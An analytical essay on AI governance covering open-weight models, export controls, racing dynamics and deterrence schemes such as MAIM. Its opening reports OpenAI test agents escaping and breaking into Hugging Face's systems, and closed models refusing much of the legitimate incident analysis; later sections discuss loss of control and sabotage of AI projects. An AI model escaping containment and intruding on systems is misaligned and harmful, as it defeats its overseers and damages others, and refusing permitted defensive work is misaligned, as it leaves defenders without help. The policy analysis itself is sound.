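Supporters of open weights often cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's escaped test agents got into the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms the central part of the story. The company wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. It first tried closed models from commercial providers, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

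Fortune (2026), citing a later account, reported that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused "a large part" of the work.

Zuckerberg's claim that Hugging Face used open models to patch its systems goes further than the company's disclosure. Hugging Face reports that GLM-5.2, an open model, analysed the log. It also describes closing the holes, rebuilding machines and replacing passwords and keys, but does not credit an open model with that work. Closed models carried out the attack, so keeping their weights private had not prevented it.

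Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A vetted list could spare defenders such refusals, but it would not provide the other benefit Hugging Face reports, that the stolen passwords in the log never left its own systems.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos of SaferAI, who replies that this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face has skilled engineers and its own computers. Most hospitals could also download GLM-5.2 but would have nobody to run it during an attack.

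### How many months a developer can withhold a capability

A developer can keep a capability out of general circulation by withholding its model's weights, but only until someone publishes an open model that matches it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay by taking an open model's score on an index of tests and finding the first day a publicly sold closed model scored at least as high.

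Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind by this measure when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Since no better open model appeared, the gap grew by a day each day and stood at 93 days on December 3. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other estimates cover different abilities and dates:

| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
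| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking, best open model GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, best open model GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, best open model Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. By mid-2026 the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for models from most of 2025, but Epoch AI's later figure does not show it narrowing further. All these estimates count from a closed model's release, and Raschka notes that developers may have had the ability earlier in unreleased models.

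Suppose a developer trains a model that finds flaws in power-grid software and offers it only to grid operators. If the usual lag holds, anyone will be able to download a similar model within about half a year. It may take longer if outsiders cannot query the original and so cannot distil it. A shortage of chips could also slow the followers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computers abroad. Open developers could also choose not to publish, but every developer able to build such a model would have to hold back, because a single release would make it available to everyone.

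The value of the delay depends on how long defences take to prepare. Six months is enough to find and fix many software flaws if defenders can use the model. Amodei expects defences against an engineered virus to take several years in the best case, so a six-month delay would cover only the start of that work.

### A vulnerable world, or a resilient one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the general case for restriction in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because they need materials that are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

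Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, no authority can reliably settle problems between states, and people have such varied motives that a few would cause mass destruction if they could. Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim to know that it is true.

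The more users who can cause a catastrophe, the more likely one becomes. If *N* people can each cause a catastrophe, and each has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If a million people have the capability and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it, the result is about 63%. With 10,000 people, it is about 1%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against restriction, which they call "nonproliferation", in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that anyone can enforce it, since the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that it is brittle, because a society that relies on nobody having a dangerous model is unprepared when somebody gets one. They would instead build resilience through many overlapping defences that still work after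 one of them fails. Most of these would be outside the model. A model that writes an email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, and Anthropic's models had a similar problem with Hugging Face's log. An email provider, however, can check the sender and the links.

The same calculation can include resilience. If defences stop 99% of attempts, the risk with a million users falls from 63% to about 1%, the same as if 99% of them had lost access. So the choice between restricting access and building defences depends partly on which is achievable. Resilience is the better choice against hacking, because defenders can repair software and recover from an attack that gets through. Bostrom's argument is much stronger for engineered pandemics, because nobody has defences that good against them and one success could kill millions. This favours filtering information about biological threats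 out of the training data of open models, which makes little difference to ordinary users.

Bostrom acknowledges that enough surveillance to stop nearly everyone could entrench tyranny. Restriction on a smaller scale can give defenders some months to prepare, but only if they have access to the restricted model. One country also cannot impose it alone. If the United States stopped its own companies from publishing weights, people everywhere could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is stronger than any American open model.

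## National race: the case for one country staying ahead

If one country chooses not to build a dangerous technology, another may build it anyway. Supporters of a national race conclude that a country they trust, in practice the United States, should reach the most advanced AI first and stay ahead.

Supporters of a national race make four claims. The most advanced AI will give whoever has it decisive military and economic power. Some state will build it, whatever the others do. Victory for a hostile state would be worse than victory for a friendly one, and perhaps permanent. A trusted state must therefore lead.

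Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. To show what a technological lead can do, he pointed to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He estimated that the coalition's technology was perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead. Once AI automates AI research, he argued, it could fit decades of progress into a few years, so a lead of a year or two might be just as decisive. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, wrote that AI would probably become the most powerful and strategic technology in history.

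Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, suggests why a hostile country's victory in the race might last. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which limits how far they can go. Powerful AI could remove that limit. The paper cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring against the population. Dictatorships have often fallen when soldiers or police refused orders, so a ruler who didn't need them would be much harder to remove.

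### Who would run the winning project

Aschenbrenner thought no start-up could handle superintelligence or keep it from foreign spies. He expected the US government to take charge by about 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies working for it much as defence contractors do. The core researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would have a military-style chain of command. Allied democracies would join, and other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits.

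In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Congress would fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department would give the project's supplies the highest priority.

The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb for about $2 billion, or $30 billion in today's money. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the think tank Brookings. A government AI project would therefore add authority and secrecy more than money.

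The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 instead left private companies to build the models. The government would remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres, buy AI for its own use and promote American chips and models abroad. The plan also encouraged open-weight models and called for stricter enforcement of export controls.

Amodei's version relies on an alliance. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that democracies secure the AI supply chain, deny adversaries its key parts and use the resulting lead for military superiority. They would offer AI's benefits to any country that supported them, until their rivals saw more to gain from joining than from competing. Allies matter greatly because the Netherlands makes the machines essential for chipmaking and Taiwan makes most of the chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he added that companies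 in democracies should agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress.

| Version | Who would hold the weights | Who would decide what to train next |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | A secured national project | The government |
| Commission's "Manhattan Project" | Not settled; companies would work under contract | The government would set the goal |
| AI Action Plan | Companies | Companies |
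| Amodei's alliance | Companies in democracies | Companies, within agreed limits |

### Washington's position in late 2026

Trump has continued to support a race led by private companies. When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026, he responded "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. Later that month, the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which the industry would largely police itself.

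On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

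The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and began building a system for companies to report incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate late notification, but that the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

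On November 19 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that AI was "almost completely good", though its "bad elements" needed careful management. Reports of his next remark differ. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist regulation". The second version would leave more room for American rules, but in both he went on to oppose "anything to control and stifle" the technology. The White House already planned to press the G20 countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*.

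Three days before the speech, the same government filed one of its broadest restrictions yet on AI chips. The government regulates what foreigners can buy much more heavily than what American companies can build.

### How a limit on chips limits AI

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Under the 2023 version, a data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. Nvidia's H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, for a score of about 16,000. A second test, based on performance relative to chip size, covers some weaker chips that buyers could combine in large numbers.

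The US government has not always kept to the limit. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 is as fast as the H100 and has more memory.

A shortage of chips slows training. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and developers might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 100,000 chips would do about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. A company with 10,000 chips would need almost two and a half years to do the same work, and its rivals would have newer models by then.

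The limit also applies to running the finished model. If each chip can run ten agents, a country with 100,000 chips could run a million agents, and one with 10,000 could run 100,000. The second country's government could pool the country's chips for a single training run and match its rival's model, but it would still have fewer agents. Since agents now do part of AI research, it would also be slower to develop the next model. Anthropic similarly argues that experiments take compute, so a developer with more chips can try more ideas and find more ways to use its chips efficiently.

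The United States has a wide lead over China in AI hardware. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from the Chinese company Huawei, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes the head of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips", not money. Brookings thinks money is part of the problem, at least for start-ups. Alibaba, one of the richest Chinese developers, planned to spend about two-thirds as much in three years as Microsoft spent in one.

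Critics often object that export controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Anthropic replies that Beijing began spending heavily on chips years before the controls, and that China still cannot make enough of the best ones. That is true so far, but the controls also guarantee Huawei business that would otherwise go to Nvidia, and the effect of that could take a decade to show.

### Smuggling, rented chips and the Senate hearing

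One of the two main ways Chinese developers get American chips is by buying smuggled hardware. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Anthropic. If a server with eight chips costs about $300,000, that would be roughly 67,000 chips. If they were H100s, they would provide only about 4% of the computing power OpenAI could use at the end of 2025. That would not close the gap in compute, but it could be enough to train a strong model, since the chips could finish the training run described above in four and a half months.

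Other developers rent access to restricted chips abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, trained their main models on such chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This was legal because American law controlled the sale of chips but not remote use of them. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote use, but the bill had not passed the Senate when Anthropic published its paper in May.

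In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need one for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American-owned company. This hurts the other half of the strategy, getting the world to build on American technology, because a Malaysian firm that must wait for Washington's permission has more reason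 to consider Huawei.

On December 3 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about smuggling and about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, warned of smugglers, intermediaries in third countries and remote access. Elizabeth Warren, its leading Democrat, accused Huang of putting profit before national security and repeatedly lying to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang told Scott, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged the smuggling before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

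The admission shows that chips are being smuggled, but not how many. It also suggests that the controls are restricting access, since nobody would risk prison to smuggle chips that were easy to buy.

Amodei believes much better enforcement is possible. In September he predicted that restrictions on chips and distillation, if carried out well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period he considers most important for world politics. The prediction depends on closing several gaps at once, because a developer who can no longer rent chips in Malaysia may try to buy smuggled ones.

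### China's answer

China's government describes AI as a matter for cooperation rather than a contest. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 says every country, whatever its size or political system, has an equal right to develop AI. It opposes exclusive blocs, technological monopolies and measures that disrupt the supply chain, a clear reference to American controls. In July 2025 China added an action plan that supports open-source development and help for poorer countries, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. At the Shenzhen summit, President Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

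*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) is a reply to Amodei from the state-run newspaper Global Times. It contrasts American restrictions with China's open models, which it says have more than 10 billion downloads. It reports that the commerce ministry said the American accusations of distillation had no basis in fact or law. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese competitors.

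These positions suit China's interests too. A country short of chips would oppose limits on chips, and free models win users for Chinese technology. The Chinese government also limits openness at home by requiring public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Anthropic thinks Chinese companies have begun keeping their best models private.

Xiang Ligang, another of the paper's experts, made the stronger criticism that Amodei wants China to cooperate on pacing while trying to hold China back. Anthropic argues that the two aims are compatible because China will negotiate more seriously when it is far behind. The history of nuclear weapons suggests otherwise. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were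 roughly equal. A country that is far behind may prefer to catch up before accepting limits that would keep it behind.

### Is the lead long enough to use?

Brookings estimates that China's best models are "several months or more" behind America's, and Anthropic gave a similar estimate in May. The best Chinese open model trailed by about three months in December by the measure in the previous section, which doesn't count unreleased American models. Anthropic wants America to have a lead of 12 to 24 months.

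The faster AI improves, the more each month of a lead matters. If AI ability, by some measure, doubled every four months, a three-month lead would make the leader's AI about 1.7 times as capable as its rival's. A one-year lead would make it 8 times as capable, and a two-year lead 64 times. This is the best reason to think a modest lead could become decisive.

But a state also needs time to turn a better model into power. In computer security, that may take weeks. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and combines software flaws by itself, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had it. New missiles, factories and trained crews take years, during which the rival can catch up. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years but did not stop the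 Soviet Union from building one. A rival that already has nuclear weapons could also threaten to use them while it still can.

Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. That is more plausible than a single victory, but it weakens the case for a crash programme, because the United States would have to keep its lead year after year, even while it slowed down to make its own systems safe. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said he still worried about a race, particularly one between equals, and saw no conflict between that worry and export controls. A wide lead would allow more caution, but any time spent on caution would shorten the lead by the same amount.

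### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that China's government is racing to build superintelligence and use it to dominate others. He says the idea of such a race is largely American, and that companies use it to argue against regulation. He also warns that the race could become real, because a country that believes its rival is racing for a decisive weapon has reason to start racing too.

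China's published policy mostly supports his view. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services, with agents and smart devices in use across most of the economy by 2030. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the race within a few years would be unlikely to use its scarce chips this way.

Some Chinese companies do aim higher. DeepSeek's founder has named artificial general intelligence as the company's goal, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive set out a path to superintelligence. The Chinese government could quickly take over their work if it changed its mind, and a secret programme would not appear in published plans. Anthropic adds that China could gain an advantage with slightly worse models if it put them to use faster in its economy and army.

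These replies justify watching China closely and perhaps restricting its access to chips, which would slow a secret programme as well as a public one. They do much less to justify a Manhattan Project. If China is not close to building superintelligence, the United States could start the race it fears by rushing to build superintelligence first.

### Who is "the country"?

Scott told the Senate committee that the race was about "our nation leading" and creating opportunities for Americans. American companies now hold the weights and decide what to train next. The government decides which foreigners may buy chips, and it has taken more control over the models it uses. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum to put the most advanced AI "into the hands of America's warfighters and intelligence professionals", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The memorandum also bars suppliers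 from disabling models in military use without approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

The public has much less say. Americans can vote, but not on what OpenAI trains next, and the September accord is voluntary. People in allied countries cannot vote in American elections, though an American lead would affect them too.

The case for trusting the United States with advanced AI rests mainly on its being a democracy. Anthropic's warning about automated repression applies to any government that no longer needs people to enforce its orders. If the winning country's courts, legislature and voters could not control its AI, its people would have lost much of what was supposed to make its victory better than a rival's.

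## How rivals behave in a race: less caution and threats of sabotage

A country that wants to stay ahead in AI has to decide how much of its lead to give up to make its systems safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies that decision with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its model shows why a close race can lead even competitors who worry about the risks to take fewer precautions. The model leaves out the possibility that rivals might sabotage each other's projects, which some later writers treat as a grave danger of racing and others as a way to prevent a race.

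### Why a close race makes everyone less careful

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

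Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to it, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ, so its chance of building a working AI would be just under *s* − Δ. If the follower lets the leader win instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what a rival's success is worth. Cutting corners pays when

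*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can work this out too, so it sets its safety at Δ/*e*, capped at 1, to give the follower no reason to undercut it.

If the two capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the lead is 0.3. With enmity at 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With enmity at 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. With enmity at 0.3 or lower, the leader can be completely safe.

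The formula assumes that the follower cares about its own risk. A follower that took no precautions would score 0.5, and the leader could beat it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, even if enmity were low. Fear that a rival is reckless can therefore reduce the leader's safety as much as enmity can.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. A longer lead does allow more safety in the paper's model, which gives some support to the case for a national race. But policies that lengthen a lead may also increase enmity. If chip restrictions raised the lead (Δ) from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity (*e*) from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

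### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger before anyone knows how long the lead will be. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). The higher μ is, the more skill matters relative to risk-taking in deciding who wins. The table applies their formulas to μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
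|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When all teams know each other's capability, adding more teams increases the danger because the top two are likely to be closer together. This knowledge is itself dangerous because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, will take fewer safety precautions. A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to choose one level of safety for every situation.

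Both results have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the danger, because a weak and desperate team is less likely to win. When μ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are no use as forecasts, because nobody can measure a country's lead on the same scale as its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues list some of the model's simplifications, including that all teams feel the same enmity and that any information they have about capabilities is exact. No team can withdraw, sign an agreement or sabotage another. This affects the result about information, because knowledge in the model can only intensify the rivalry, whereas real governments could also use it to check that others were keeping a promise.

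Another objection, from a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race*, is that a team may need some kinds of safety for its AI to be effective at all. This is true of everyday reliability, since customers and armies both want systems that follow instructions. But this need offers less protection against a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave.

Rendall and colleagues also expect a real race to take time and money away from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to do such research together. Even careful developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects have the chips to compete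 at the frontier, which is one reason to think the number of serious competitors is closer to five than to 72.

### The Manhattan Trap

The model assumes that the teams will race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) ask whether a state that accepts the usual reasons for racing should race at all. Those reasons rest on the beliefs that superintelligence will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs for the sake of argument and try to show that these assumptions make a race too dangerous.

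They argue that a "decisive" improvement would have to be sudden, because rivals could match a gradual one or intervene before it was complete. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or a much weaker state could still threaten to destroy its opponent's cities.

A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack first. It might strike data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such an attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing. The United States might hide the project, but that would be very hard given its size. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Better security could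 stop rivals from copying the work to keep up, but that would give them more reason to attack.

The second danger is that a system's makers lose control of it. A system that could defeat every army would then threaten them too, and the sudden improvement that gave it that power would leave them little time to invent and test new safeguards.

The third danger is that whoever commanded such a system could use it against domestic opponents as well as foreign armies, so courts and elections would depend on the goodwill of a few people. A secret, hurried project would give the public no chance to decide how to restrain them.

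The argument about domestic power follows quite directly from the belief that superintelligence is decisive. Katzke and Futerman are asking whether it would be better to have no winner. A supporter of racing could answer that democracy has a better chance under an American winner than a Chinese one, but that only compares two possible winners.

The belief in a decisive weapon explains why a loss of control would be so harmful, but it doesn't establish how likely one is. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues point out in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* that people who expect the first superintelligence to dominate the world also assume that its operators can control it. Someone who thinks control will be fairly easy could expect a sudden leap in ability and still consider the risk small.

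The argument about war is the least certain. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, China would have less reason to attack an American project, and the United States would have less reason to rush one.

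Katzke and Futerman dismiss the case of the unaware rival too quickly. China's government might start racing later, or a Chinese company might develop advanced AI without the government joining the race. The United States could reasonably want to be ahead in either case, but it would have to weigh the value of a head start against the chance that its own project would alert China.

### What winning alone is worth

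Many supporters of racing believe that states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman say the dangers of racing make the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back while the other races gets 0.

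Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is then worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is more than 1/9, about 11%, so even inspectors who missed much of the cheating could give each side enough confidence to keep an agreement.

The result depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If a state valued it at 9, it would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would not race before holding back itself. If it valued racing alone at more than 10, it would race even if it were certain that the rival would not, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. A president who trusts both the engineers and the country's own institutions might well put the value that high. The disagreement is therefore largely about how good a "victory" would be for the winner, which game theory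 cannot settle.

Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing is rational. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it holds back. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, so it prefers the 10% risk. The example leaves out the dangers of war and of tyranny at home, which would count against racing. If an agreement with inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%, holding back would be safer.

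*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Such arguments give those who believe superintelligence would be decisive a good reason to seek an agreement, but don't show that a reliable one is achievable. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. But companies also need enormous data centres to serve ordinary customers, so the buildings alone would be weak evidence of a superintelligence project.

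The argument also doesn't apply to everyone who wants the United States to lead. A government can try to keep a general advantage in technology, for instance by limiting chip exports, without expecting any one system to decide the contest. Katzke and Futerman accept this and argue specifically against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree that a bid for sole control would invite attack, but they think the threat of attack could create stability. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), along with measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to strengthen the economy.

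The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, no state dares to seek superintelligence for itself because rivals would disable the project first. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would feel threatened whether or not the project's makers kept control of their AI, since losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it could let the makers dominate everyone else.

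The attacks would form an escalation ladder:

1. Spies read the messages of AI researchers and get into their devices and offices.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Cyberattacks openly disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons physically destroy those sites.
5. The conflict spreads to large-scale attacks or to targets unrelated to AI.

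The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully automated recursive self-improvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI, each working at 100 times a human researcher's pace. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think that starting this process at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lead to a loss of control.

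The blogger TheZvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguishes the prediction that states will by default threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects from the recommendation that they organise these threats and make them safer. Either would require states to be able to see and disable one another's projects. The recommendation also needs red lines that each side understands and a way to limit retaliation.

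### Seeing a project and stopping it

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals' AI projects are relatively easy to observe, because a giant data centre is hard to hide and one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone could be enough to spy on most AI companies. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than they admit. A satellite can photograph a building but not the work its computers are doing. The data centres would have looked no different from outside while OpenAI's agents were solving the Navier–Stokes problem.

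Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. (Their article appeared in *AI Frontiers*, which the Center for AI Safety funds.) They are right, but under MAIM governments would attack based on what they can see, so mistakes would do more harm. Inspections would help, although they could also reveal secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would examine code on site and report only whether it broke the rules. Limiting the reports in this way might also avoid part of the problem in the racing model, where teams cut corners because they know exactly how strong their rivals are.

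Hendrycks and colleagues note that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They expect cyberattacks to be enough to stop a rival's project in most cases, partly because training runs often go wrong by themselves, which would make sabotage hard to recognise.

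Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues had already made this critique at RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government. The objection is strong against large-scale attacks but weaker against smaller acts of sabotage, since a few well-placed hackers might ruin a training run. TheZvi doubts that this would achieve much either, because sabotage might delay a project by only a few months, and human saboteurs will find it harder to do damage as AIs take over more of the work and check it for errors.

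Another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to the RAND critics, is that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason not to try. If a state values sole control at 100 times the project's cost, it gains on average from trying even if sabotage succeeds nine times in ten. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this weakness, because a state that starts a nuclear war can lose far more than the weapons it used.

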